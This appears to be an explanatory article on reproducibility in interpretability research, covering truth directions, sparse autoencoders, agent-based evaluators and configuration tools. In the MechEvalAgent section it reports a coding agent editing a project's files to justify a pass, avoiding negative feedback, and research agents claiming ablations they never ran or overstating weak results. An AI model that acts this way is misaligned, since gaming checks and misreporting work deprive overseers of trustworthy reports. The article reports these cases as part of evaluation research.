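# Reproducibility in interpretability research: configurations, logs and shared artifacts

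## What does it mean to reproduce an interpretability result?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network while it runs. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a long series of computations and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. Interpretability researchers record the intermediate numbers, look for structure in them, and often change them to see whether the output changes. Reproducing such a result means getting it again from what the original researchers published. "Getting it again" can mean several things, which require different kinds of evidence.

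### Inside one short sentence

A model given the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This sentence has about eight, counting the full stop. For each token the model holds a vector, a list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) focuses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. In that model, the example sentence produces roughly 250 such vectors, one per token after each layer. An activation is any vector that a model computes at one location for one token. Some activations are residual stream vectors. Others come from the components inside each layer, namely attention heads, which carry information from one token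 to another, and feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which work on each token separately.

A hook point is a named location in the model where code can read or overwrite activations, such as the residual stream after layer 15. Because it covers every token position, specifying a single vector also requires the position, such as the closing full stop.

That location comes from an experiment in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which gave LLaMA-2-13B two solved examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Marks and Tegmark then ran a second prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and stored the residual stream at every token and layer. Next they ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing one vector with its counterpart from the Toronto run, and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.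 This procedure is called activation patching. The swaps that mattered fell into three groups: at the city name, at the last word of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the second group held the truth value of the whole statement, and for LLaMA-2-13B they went on to study layer 15 at the full stop.

### Features and steering vectors

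Individual neurons tend to fire in unrelated contexts, which makes them hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations to get around this. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in two steps:

f = s(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation and b_dec is a learned offset, subtracted at the start and added back at the end. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and multiplying by it gives a raw score for how strongly each feature responds to x. The vector b_enc shifts those scores up or down. The activation function s then sets most of them to zero, which gives f, the list of feature activations. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's decoder direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from the few features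 still active. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets so that x̂ comes close to x.

Variants differ mainly in s. A ReLU function replaces negative scores with zero and relies on a training penalty to keep the list sparse, while TopK keeps the k largest scores and discards the rest. Gated SAEs decide separately whether a feature is on and how strongly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, worked with all three designs, at sizes up to 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. They also point out that features have no inherent order, because shuffling the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way leaves the function the SAE computes unchanged. "Feature 1466" therefore identifies a feature only within a particular file of weights.

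Steering is a simpler operation. During a run, the researcher replaces an activation x with x + a·v, where v is the steering vector and a is a number that sets its strength. One common way to find v is the difference of means. The researcher collects activations for two contrasting sets of inputs, such as true and false statements, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

A column of W_dec can also serve as v, in which case the experiment steers with an SAE feature.

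### Three tests of one claim

Terms related to reproducibility are often used loosely. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026), for a new track at one of the largest machine learning conferences, invites work on the "reproducibility, replicability, and generalizability" of published claims but doesn't define the three words. They are easier to distinguish when applied to a single claim, such as the claim that a particular direction in a particular model represents whether a statement is true or false.

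Marks and Tegmark computed v for LLaMA-2-13B by difference of means, from true and false statements about cities and their negations. They then added it while the model judged false statements of another kind, about the meanings of Spanish words. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. The effect they report is

(D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

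which is 0 if steering does nothing and 1 if the model accepts false statements as confidently as it accepts true ones. They got 0.85. Subtracting v from true statements, with the formula turned round, gave 0.97. A direction that they fitted to the same data by logistic regression, a standard method for training classifiers, reached only 0.33 and 0.52, although it sorted the Spanish statements about equally well.

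A rerun executes the original code again with the original data and artifacts. For this claim, it requires the repository and datasets that Marks and Tegmark released, the LLaMA-2-13B weights, and a software environment in which the code still works. The rerun passes if it produces 0.85 and 0.97, or values within a tolerance fixed beforehand. Passing would show that the published code produces the published numbers, but the rerun would also repeat any mistake in that code.

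Independent reproduction tests the same claim with newly written code or newly trained artifacts. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a framework for building interpretability experiments out of reusable steps, did this for the truth direction, computing it afresh and obtaining 0.88 and 0.98. That is good evidence against a coding accident. The paper's grid of classifier accuracies matches less well, and one of its 24 values differs from the original by 10.53 percentage points. The paper also records activations at layer 14, where Marks and Tegmark give layer 15, and does not explain the change. One team may count layers from zero and the other from one, or they may have used different layers.

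Reproducing a result with new code but the same model and statements keeps any flaws in the statements. For example, the wording alone may reveal the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this with a classifier that uses only short word sequences and nothing from a model. After training on number comparisons, it scored 0.49 on the Spanish statements, which is chance, while the published classifiers scored 0.97. So wording does not explain the transfer between topics.

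Plausibility is harder to rule out as an explanation. Marks and Tegmark also built a direction from likely and unlikely text with no factual content, and it still produced effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the Spanish statements. True statements in the Spanish dataset are nearly always the probable ones (r = 0.95). Marks and Tegmark's better evidence against plausibility is that classifiers trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Bayat Makou and colleagues steered on the same Spanish statements, so their close agreement on 0.88 and 0.98 does not settle whether the direction represents truth or plausibility.

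A finding generalizes if it holds for new inputs, tasks or models. The evidence that the truth direction generalizes is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on simple statements carry over to logical transformations and question answering, but that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models. Poulis and colleagues trained a classifier on affirmative city statements at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, it classified affirmative statements almost perfectly but inverted the labels on almost all negated ones. The inversion disappeared in the middle layers. For arithmetic, a usable direction emerged only in much later layers.

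*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in the larger Llama-3.3-70B, classifiers transferred well among five types of truth, but classifiers trained on sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) failed on those five. Training on all the domains together still gave a direction that worked across them. A failed transfer is therefore evidence against the direction tested, but a more general one may still exist. On this evidence, the claim holds up for simple factual statements, in capable models and at suitable layers, but is much weaker for truth in general.

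When a researcher moves to another model, it is also unclear what would count as the same finding. A vector from LLaMA-2-13B has the wrong number of dimensions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the researcher has to compute a new one and argue that it corresponds to the old one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways two mechanisms might correspond: their function, their position in the network, the point in training when they appear, their relations to other components, and their geometry. He tested some of these on attention heads that attend to the preceding token, in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine training runs per size. The heads appeared at around 1,000 training steps in almost all runs, but their positions varied much more. A claim about when such heads form would therefore hold across these models, but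 a claim about their position might not.

### What configurations, logs and artifacts contribute

A configuration is a machine-readable description of what an experiment should do, kept separate from the code that runs it. It specifies the model and its exact version, the dataset, the hook point and the strength a. With a configuration, someone rerunning the experiment doesn't have to guess the settings. It matters more for an independent reproduction, because someone who has never seen the original code can use it as the specification for new code. It also helps with generalization, because a researcher can change the model or the dataset and keep every other setting fixed.

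A log records what a run actually did, which helps researchers find out why two results disagree. If two runs differ in accuracy by ten points, a researcher with logs from both can check whether the activations already differed or whether the runs diverged only during classifier training. Without logs, the researcher has only the two final accuracies, which give little help in finding the cause.

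An artifact is a file that an experiment produces and that others can load, such as the vector v or the weights of an SAE. In a rerun, it lets the researcher start partway through and skip the steps that take the most compute. In an independent reproduction, the researcher should use it only for comparison, by computing a new v and measuring the angle between it and the published one. Loading the published vector would leave the computation of v untested. When testing new inputs to the same model, the researcher should load the published vector, because the question is whether the same direction still works.

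### Choices that methods sections tend to omit

Some settings are specific to interpretability, and a paper can easily omit them or mention them only in passing. The most important is the hook point. Poulis and colleagues revisit a finding by Bürger and colleagues that models represent truth along two dimensions, one of which flips sign when a sentence contains "not". At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, the two dimensions explain similar shares of the variation. But at layer 7 the flipping dimension dominates, and by the middle layers the stable one does. Reading and steering may also use different hook points. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues compute their direction at one layer and add it at seven layers.

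Token position can matter just as much. Marks and Tegmark say in a footnote that when they took activations from the last word of a statement instead of its full stop, the activations sometimes clustered by that word. Statements ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false.

With chat models, the prompt format also includes a chat template, the fixed markers that separate system instructions, user messages and model replies. Marks and Tegmark steered the model on plain text that began with two solved examples. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) uses some of the same city statements but puts them in a user message, under a system instruction to answer Yes or No. The two set-ups differ in the token at which the answer forms and in the text before it. Poulis and colleagues found that merely instructing a model to judge correctness changes the geometry of the direction.

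Precision is the number of bits used to store each value, and lower precision means coarser rounding. Bayat Makou and colleagues used 32 bits in an experiment on the small model GPT-2, but they give this setting only in a code listing in the appendix.

Scaling covers both the length of v and the factor a. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the raw difference of means for the truth direction. In another experiment, they took an SAE feature associated with California, scaled its vector to a standard length and multiplied it by 150, 420 or 2,000. At 420, some outputs contained broken words, and at 2,000, the replies to all four prompts became repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento". Readers can't reproduce a strength of 420 unless the paper also gives the length of the vector.

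### What NeurIPS asks of authors

Conference rules set a minimum standard for reproducibility. NeurIPS (2026) requires every paper to include a checklist and rejects papers without one before review. Authors answer Yes, No or N/A to each question and justify each answer in a sentence or two. One question is whether the paper discloses all the information needed to reproduce its main results, to the extent that this affects the main claims, whether or not the authors provide code and data. Authors do not have to release code, but they must provide "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", such as detailed instructions, a model checkpoint or access to a hosted model.

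A separate item covers open access to data and code, and authors may answer No. Reviewers cannot reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. Authors who release code should give the exact command and environment needed to run it. NeurIPS describes including the code behind a main experimental result as best practice in its code guidelines, and in its handbook it encourages authors to upload that code for reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026).

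Other items cover experimental settings, error bars and the source of variation they capture, computing resources, and the version of any existing dataset or model. These are useful but not specific to interpretability. The item on settings gives data splits, hyperparameters and the type of optimizer as examples, which are details of training a network. An author who computes a difference of means trains almost nothing, and could answer Yes in good faith without mentioning the token position.

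## How often can interpretability experiments be rerun successfully?

The NeurIPS checklist depends on authors' accounts of their own work, and reviewers often lack the time to run the code. No study yet gives a reliable success rate for rerunning interpretability experiments. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It presents MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that reads a project's documents, runs its code and fills in a checklist. Over 90% of the 30 interpretability projects evaluated failed at least one reproducibility check. Some of the checks have little to do with whether anyone can get the result again, so a project could fail one and still be reproducible.

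### Thirty projects and a checklist

The projects came in three groups of ten. Ten were replications, in which an AI research agent received the goal and hypothesis of an established study and had to plan and run the experiments itself. Most of these studies look for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and MLPs that together carry out a task. In one, the model has to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and the correct continuation is "Mary". Another ten were open-ended studies, in which the agent received only a question with no established answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were repositories that human researchers had released with their papers, including ROME, a method for editing facts stored in GPT models, and a study of a chess-playing network.

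The checklist has three parts. The coherence items cover whether the conclusions match the recorded results, the code carries out the plan, the effects are more than negligible, and the researchers justify their choices and report error bars or another measure of uncertainty. For the agents' projects, the checklist also includes items on following instructions.

The reproducibility part starts with four checks on execution quality. Each block of code should run without error, match its description, avoid repeating another block, and contribute to the project's goal. Next, an agent in a fresh session tries to rebuild the experiment from the plan and the code, without seeing the report. Another agent compares the outcome with the original, and the numbers must agree to within 5%. Further items cover missing steps, the software environment and stability across repeated runs.

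To test generalizability, an agent gets up to three attempts to find a new model or new data on which the finding holds in at least one example. If the project proposes a new method, the agent also tries it on a similar task.

Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and counted a checklist item as passed only if the project passed it in all three runs. Three of the authors also worked through the same checklists by hand, one author per project, rerunning the code themselves. This took 2.2 hours on average.

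### What the evaluator found

Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. On average, projects failed 60% of the execution-quality checks. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures that the human judges found, and reported another 51 that the judges had not found.

| Group | Checks passed | Failed the uncertainty check | Agreement with human judges | Human time per project |
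|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent replications | 75.0% | 10 of 10 | 86.4% | 1.0 hours |
| Agent open-ended studies | 75.7% | 10 of 10 | 80.5% | 2.3 hours |
| Human-written repositories | 78.9% | 4 of 10 | 80.5% | 3.35 hours |

Bai and colleagues then restricted the evaluator's access. One version could read only the final report, and another could read the whole repository but not run anything. Agreement with the human judges fell from above 80% to about 45% on average, roughly what coin tosses would give on pass-or-fail items. The drop is good evidence that a reader cannot settle these items without running the code. It doesn't show that reviewers who only read papers let bad work through, because both versions erred by failing too many projects.

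### How much the 90% figure means

A project counts as failing if it fails a single check, and ten of the reproducibility checks apply to every project. If each of those ten passed 78.9% of the time, independently of the others, 91% of projects would fail at least one. Real checks aren't independent and vary in difficulty, but the calculation shows that over 90% of projects can fail even when nearly four fifths of checks pass.

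Some failures also don't affect the result. A researcher who copies a block of code five times instead of writing a function fails the redundancy check, even if the code gives the right numbers. The human judges mostly didn't count this as a fault, and they agreed with the evaluator on redundancy in only 30–40% of projects. If the judges passed the project in every disagreement, adopting their verdicts would lower the 60% failure rate for execution quality by 15 points or more and remove up to about 20 of the 51 additional failures. In the agents' notebooks, later blocks also corrected many early errors.

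AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects, but reproducibility failures were also common in the human-written repositories. Over 90% of the projects, meaning at least 28, had some reproducibility failure, so at least eight of the ten human-written repositories did. Most of the projects with coherence failures came from agents. All 20 agent projects failed the uncertainty check, as did four human-written repositories. Those 24 projects make up the full 80% that had any coherence failure, so the coherence figure appears to mainly reflect missing error bars.

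Ten repositories are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and these ten are not a random sample. All had public code. Seven share a co-author, David Bau, so the sample may reflect one research group's habits more than the field's.

Requiring a pass in all three runs is strict, because one mistaken verdict is enough to fail an item. Bai and colleagues had some reason to be strict, because Claude Code, the general coding agent they built their evaluator on, tended to avoid giving negative feedback and in early runs sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. When they counted a failure only if at least two runs agreed, pass rates rose and agreement with the human judges reached 89.4%. Missing uncertainty measures remained the most common failure, followed by problems with execution quality.

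A more serious weakness is that the authors served as judges. They had designed the checklist and had an interest in the evaluator doing well, and they rated its verdicts above 4.7 out of 5 on average. Only one person judged each project, so nobody knows how often two human experts would have agreed with each other, and agreement of 80% could be close to the best possible or well below it.

### Four causes of failure

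The individual cases are more informative than the totals. They fall into four kinds, which need different remedies.

Environment failures included missing packages, models that failed to load, and arrays with the wrong shape for the residual stream or the attention heads. They occurred in both agent projects and human-written repositories. They are usually easy to notice because the program stops, but code that works around the problem can hide it. In an agent's study of how models represent uncertainty, the script switched to GPT-2 Medium if another model failed to load. The human judge criticized the agent for changing models without justification. MechEvalAgent read the code and found the condition that had triggered the switch.

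One human-written repository accompanies a method for erasing concepts from a language model. According to the paper, the authors tested the erasure by training classifiers on the edited model's activations to look for traces of the concept, and by attacking the model to try to recover it. The repository lacked both the classifier training code and the attack scripts, so a user could run the erasure but not these tests. Another repository, for a study of how models track characters' beliefs, included a notebook that would not open because a closing brace was missing. The notebook is probably quick to fix, but the missing scripts would have to come from the authors or be rewritten.

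A rerun can fail because the original study left a choice undocumented. One research agent replicated a study of how a model completes acronyms, for example "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer". It evaluated its circuit with a correlation between logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, and reported 0.66. When MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment, it got 0.72 in all three runs, which was about 9% higher and outside the 5% tolerance. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, but the agent had not mentioned this and the human judges noticed nothing wrong. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the full dataset.

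The correlation was higher on the full dataset (0.72) than on 20 examples (0.66), so using only 20 examples did not inflate the result. But a correlation from so few examples is very imprecise. If each example contributed one pair of values, the 95% interval around 0.66 would run from about 0.31 to 0.85, which includes 0.72. Error bars would have shown that the two values were compatible, and reporting the sample size would have explained why they differed.

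Such gaps are common enough that *ReproBridge* (2026), a project on making machine learning research easier to reproduce, examines how much success depends on what authors release and how much on the reproducer's skill at filling in what is missing. Similarly, the change from layer 15 to layer 14 in Bayat Makou and colleagues' reproduction of the truth direction is unexplained. An unrecorded random seed can also change the numerical results.

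**Unsupported conclusions.** In the replication with John and Mary, the agent's circuit preserved −4.2% of the model's preference for the correct name, which means that the circuit on its own slightly favoured the wrong name. But the agent wrote that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. In a study of unanswerable questions, the agent claimed that its circuit was important, although disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of the same project, describes agents that claimed to have run ablations (experiments that disable a component to see what changes) when their code showed that they had not.

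Rerunning the code is a poor way to catch this kind of failure. The code for the John and Mary study could run without errors and return −4.2% every time, and the conclusion would still be wrong. Someone has to compare the claim with the numbers, and the human judges remained useful for this. In a study of multilingual instructions, they noticed, and MechEvalAgent missed, that an agent had presented a neuron's score of +0.13 as if it applied to the whole task, when it came from translation alone.

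### Testing claims without the papers

MechEvalAgent mostly tests reruns. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) attempted something closer to independent reproduction in *Mechanist*. They took 16 recent papers on nine interpretability topics and gave AI systems only the claim to test, without access to the paper or its repository. Each system had to choose its own data, methods and controls. The researchers compared their own system, also called Mechanist, with Claude Code and with AI Scientist, an automated research system. Mechanist has a library of 32 interpretability methods, each with code and notes on its common failures.

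Three human experts and two language models scored all 48 attempts on whether the data were sufficient and properly separated into training and test sets, the design suited the claim, the system had run what it said it had, and the analysis supported the conclusion. The human experts gave Mechanist 87.2% for data, 83.3% for design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. Claude Code scored roughly 9 to 13% lower and AI Scientist 31 to 38% lower. The gaps were smaller when language models did the scoring. Mechanist's results varied by topic, from 90.3% on multimodal models to 67.4% on safety.

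Some of the reasons for the differences also appeared in MechEvalAgent's cases. AI Scientist often used up its budget dealing with missing packages, unusual dataset layouts and model checkpoint paths, and many of its runs produced only a minimal working pipeline. Claude Code handled these problems better but made weaker methodological choices. In one steering experiment, it replaced the required method with a different one. It also used a fixed steering strength, whereas Mechanist chose the strength using held-out data.

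These percentages measure how well each system conducted its experiments. A system could score well on analysis even if its results contradicted the original paper, as long as it explained the discrepancy plausibly. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 16 claims the systems reproduced, so the experiment gives no reproduction rate. They promise to publish the papers' titles and the scoring prompt with their data. Until they do, outsiders cannot check how representative or difficult the claims were.

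Bai and colleagues warn that an agent replicating a known result may rely on conclusions it has memorized. Mechanist also draws on a database of findings from about 13,000 interpretability studies, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether they removed the 16 target papers from it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that seemed to match human experts' explanations on six circuit analysis tasks, but concluded that judging agents by replication has key limitations.

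### A success rate from machine learning in general

The best comparison for a success rate comes from outside interpretability. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and fixed in advance which result an agent had to reproduce and how closely. Where the authors had released code, data and trained weights, the best of four agents reproduced 41% of the papers. Without the weights, the agent had to train the model itself, and the best rate was 27%. Without the code, the best rate was 15%.

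Release clearly matters, although the papers in the three groups may also differ in difficulty. The 41% is more surprising, because Salunkhe and colleagues had confirmed that everything needed was available for that group. The agents account for part of the shortfall. Each had one attempt per paper, and failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing budget. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort in which Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. The two sets of papers differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but an agent's failure is clearly weak evidence that a result cannot be reproduced.

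## How does a declarative configuration describe an experiment?

In the acronym study that MechEvalAgent checked, the code used only the first 20 examples, but the written plan did not mention this. Such a choice is easy to miss among a script's instructions, where it may take up only a few characters at the end of the line that loads the data. A declarative configuration puts these choices in one place, as named fields with values. The code reads the fields and runs the experiment with those values, and a limit written as `n_examples: 20` is much harder to overlook.

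The settings behind Bayat Makou and colleagues' reproduction of the truth direction would fit in a short file. They wrote theirs in Python, but in YAML, a plain-text format that many tools use for configurations, the main ones could look like this:

```
model: LLaMA-2-13B
train_on: cities + neg_cities
read:
  location: residual stream
  layer: 14
  position: final token
direction: difference of means, raw length
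add:
  layers: 8 to 14
  positions: the two around the final full stop
test_on: Spanish-English translations
```

The file describes the experiment without giving instructions for loading the model or looping over the statements, so two programs written by different people could both run the experiment.

A program can also read the file before the experiment starts and reject settings that cannot work. Kempner Institute's *Validation rules* documents such checks for a general framework for training models. The first pass applies rules that the program can check in isolation, such as the requirement that the model's width divide evenly by the number of attention heads. The second pass, just before launch, applies rules that involve several sections of the configuration. Error messages name the fields at fault, so the researcher finds the mistake in seconds rather than after hours of computing.

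Validation catches settings that cannot work, but a setting can pass and still be a poor choice. For training on activations stored on disk, the 2024 source code of SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, checks that the directory exists and holds enough activations for the planned run. Activations from the wrong layer would pass both checks. Similarly, "last word" and "full stop" are both valid token positions, but Marks and Tegmark found that the choice between them can change the result.

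Configurations in a shared format also make experiments easier to compare, because a standard text-comparison tool can list every line that differs. If Marks and Tegmark had published a file like the one above, the tool would have shown `layer: 15` against `layer: 14`. Readers would have noticed the difference immediately, though they would still have had to find out whether the two teams used different layers or just counted them differently.

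A third use is the sweep, which runs the same experiment several times with different values in one field, such as steering strengths of 150, 420 and 2,000. A program writes one configuration per value and copies everything else unchanged, which avoids the stray edits that a researcher can easily leave in place when changing a script by hand between runs.

### A training configuration, field by field

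SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* includes a complete configuration for a small run, which trains an SAE on a one-layer model of children's stories. These are its main fields:

| Field | Value in the tutorial | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| `model_name` | tiny-stories-1L-21M | The model that supplies the activations |
| `hook_name` | blocks.0.hook_mlp_out | The hook point, here the output of the first layer's MLP |
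| `dataset_path` | TinyStories, already split into tokens | The text that the model reads |
| `context_size` | 256 | Tokens in each passage of text |
| `sae` | Standard | The type of SAE, here ReLU with a sparsity penalty |
| `d_in` | 1,024 | The width of the activations |
| `d_sae` | 16,384 | The number of features |
| `l1_coefficient` | 5 | The strength of the sparsity penalty |
| `lr` | 0.00005 | The learning rate, or size of each adjustment in training |
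| `train_batch_size_tokens` | 4,096 | Tokens per training step |
| `seed` | 42 | The random choices |
| `dtype` | float32 | The precision, here 32 bits |

The tutorial calculates the total amount of training data from two other numbers. It plans 30,000 steps with 4,096 tokens in each:

30,000 × 4,096 = 122,880,000 tokens

The 122.88 million training tokens make 480,000 passages of 256 tokens each. However, one sentence in the documentation gives the batch size as `train_batch_size_tokens` multiplied by `context_size`. A single step would then use more than a million tokens, and the budget would run out after about 117 steps. That sentence conflicts with the documentation's own definition of the field, which measures the batch in tokens, and with the 2024 source code, which draws batches of that many individual activations. So 122.88 million tokens over 30,000 steps is almost certainly right.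 Readers can resolve the conflict because the field is defined and the code is public. A paper that gave "a batch size of 4,096" without a unit would have been harder to interpret.

The `sae` field contains its own set of fields, which depends on the type of SAE. A standard SAE needs a penalty strength, while a TopK SAE needs k instead and has no penalty field. This nesting rules out some meaningless combinations before any check runs.

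Several fields only make sense together. The tutorial sets `normalize_activations` to an option that rescales the activations before they reach the SAE. In the 2024 code, this option multiplies every activation by

√d_in / (average length of an activation)

so that the average length becomes √1,024, or 32. The penalty strength of 5 depends on this scale. If all activations and reconstructions doubled in length, the squared reconstruction error would quadruple, but a penalty on the sum of feature activations would only double. The same coefficient would therefore push less strongly towards sparsity. A researcher who copies the 5 into another experiment but omits the normalization gets a different trade-off between sparse and accurate.

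Precision also depends on more than one field. The SAELens documentation recommends switching on `autocast` and `autocast_lm` to speed up training on suitable hardware. These options let some operations run at lower precision, even when `dtype` is float32. The documentation also warns that SAEs often train poorly, for unknown reasons, when `dtype` is bfloat16, a 16-bit format.

The tutorial configuration specifies the model and the dataset by name but gives no revision for either. If someone later uploads a corrected dataset under the same name, the same configuration will train an SAE on different text.

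### Why researchers need to save the defaults

The guide to version 6 of SAELens contains a second configuration with the same model, hook point, dataset, SAE width, learning rate and seed. A reader who compares the two line by line can immediately see two differences. The second configuration uses passages of 512 tokens instead of 256, and 100 million training tokens instead of 122.88 million.

Other differences are harder to see. In the tutorial, the sparsity penalty grows to full strength over the first 1,500 steps, and the learning rate falls during the last 6,000. The guide's example has no fields for either schedule, so the library uses its defaults. To find out how far the schedules differ, a researcher needs the resolved configuration, which lists every default value explicitly.

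Defaults can also change between versions of the same library, as they did in version 6 for JumpReLU SAEs. In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has its own threshold. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and lower scores become zero. The thresholds are learned during training, which is difficult because a small shift in a threshold usually has no effect but can abruptly switch a feature on or off. The usual solution is to estimate the effect of a shift from scores close to the threshold. The bandwidth sets how close they have to be.

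SAELens raised the default bandwidth fifty-fold, from 0.001 to 0.05, and the default starting threshold ten-fold, from 0.001 to 0.01. The guide explains that the wider bandwidth makes these SAEs "more responsive during training", but it gives no measurements of how different the resulting SAEs are. The training documentation suggests that the values matter a good deal. It recommends a bandwidth of 0.01 for one form of the sparsity penalty and 2.0 for another, which Anthropic developed. If the penalty fails to reduce the number of active features, the documentation first suggests increasing the bandwidth.

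Suppose a researcher trained a JumpReLU SAE with version 5 and left the bandwidth and threshold out of the configuration. Version 6 has a new nested format, so the old file needs some editing before it will run. If the researcher only moves the existing fields to their new places, the SAE will train with the new default bandwidth and threshold, and the file will not show the change. A resolved configuration from the original run would have contained both old values, and the researcher could have copied them across.

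Version 6 also removed options. Two were redundant, since `hook_layer` repeated information from the hook name and `expansion_factor` was another way to set the number of features. Others affected training. Users can no longer choose how to initialize the offset b_dec, which now always starts at zero. The library also now determines how the decoder is initialized and whether it is normalized. An old experiment that used a different setting has no equivalent in the new format. Even a fully resolved version 6 configuration has no field for the starting value of b_dec, which is set only in the code. The resolved configuration therefore has to include the exact library version, or it will not be enough to repeat the run.

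Some tools save much of this automatically. Hydra, a widely used Python tool, assembles a configuration from files and from changes that the user types on the command line. Hydra's *Output/Working directory* explains that each run gets a new folder, named by default with the date and time. The folder contains the assembled configuration, Hydra's own settings, a separate list of the command-line changes, and a log file. Hydra also records its own version and the sources it used to assemble the configuration.

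However, Hydra can save only the values that pass through it. If a Hydra file leaves out the bandwidth and SAELens fills it in later, the file Hydra saves will lack it too. It is safest for the library that applies the defaults to save the resolved configuration after applying them. SAELens stores the training settings in `cfg.json` alongside a published SAE, and its documentation encourages newcomers to copy values from there.

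The original configuration is still worth keeping. In the SAELens tutorial, the learning rate falls during the last fifth of training, and the code computes 6,000 steps from that fraction. The resolved file contains only the number 6,000. If someone halves the length of the run and reuses the resolved file, the learning rate will fall during the last two fifths of training.

### DreamReader's files

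Three interpretability tools describe experiments in different ways. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for diffusion models that relies on YAML files and Hydra. Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The same component runs at every step, so researchers must specify the step as well as the component when they intervene.

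DreamReader has separate workflows for locating important components, steering, connecting two models, and training SAEs. Each has YAML files for its inputs, dataset and reports. The user normally edits one file and launches one or more jobs, and Hydra can collect their results into a single report. Every run also records what the paper calls a fingerprint: the model, the dataset version, the random seeds, the split between training and test data, and the full specification of the intervention. The fingerprint does not include library versions, so it would not protect against a change of defaults like the one in SAELens.

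In one of the paper's experiments, Prakash and colleagues trained an intervention to add spectacles to generated images, then used a sweep to apply it to three regions of the same model. For the prompt "A photo of Simba", the intervention worked in the region that processes the image first. For "A photo of Jack Sparrow", it worked best in the region that processes it last. Hydra and the reporting tools showed these results side by side. But the automatic score for how well each Jack Sparrow image matched its prompt was lowest for the intervention that worked best, at 0.2464 compared with 0.3205 for no intervention. The prompt does not mention spectacles, so there was no reason to expect a successful edit to raise the score. The sweep kept the comparison fair, but somebody still had to choose a suitable measure or look at the images.

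Not everything in DreamReader fits into YAML. The paper's sample code for connecting two models is a Python program that takes a data loader and an optimizer as ready-made objects. A text file can describe how to build these objects but can't contain them. Prakash and colleagues also don't report any test in which someone else repeated an experiment from its files and fingerprint.

### Interventions as data in pyvene

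The *pyvene* library (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies the declarative idea to a smaller unit, the single intervention. In most earlier libraries, a researcher wrote an intervention as code that ran during the model's computation. In pyvene, the researcher writes a Python dictionary, a set of named fields, that specifies the layer, the component and the type of intervention. The library then attaches the necessary code to the model. Because the dictionary is data, pyvene can save it to a file, and users can share it alongside the model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets.

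The first example in the pyvene paper sets a few numbers in GPT-2 to zero while the model reads "The capital of Spain is". The configuration dictionary contains layer 0, the MLP output and the intervention type. The researcher supplies the token position, the affected dimensions and the replacement values later, when running the model. The next example replaces the same numbers with values from "The capital of Italy is", which requires only small changes to that later call. It is convenient that one dictionary serves both experiments, but someone who has only the dictionary can't tell which experiment it came from. Although pyvene allows a constant replacement value in the dictionary, anyone who wants to share a whole experiment has to save the other arguments too.

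The token position in that first example also shows why a precise format is useful. Python counts from zero, so position 3 is the fourth token, but a comment in the code calls it the third. In a later example, Wu and colleagues use position 3 for "Italy" and correctly call it the fourth token. The number in the code identifies one token even though the descriptions disagree.

To demonstrate the library, Wu and colleagues repeated an experiment from the paper that introduced ROME, a method for editing facts in GPT models. The experiment gives GPT2-XL the text "The Space Needle is in downtown" and adds noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", which makes the correct answer, Seattle, less likely. It then restores the original activations at one token position and layer at a time and measures how much of Seattle's probability returns. With 48 layers, seven token positions and three kinds of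 component, this takes 1,008 runs.

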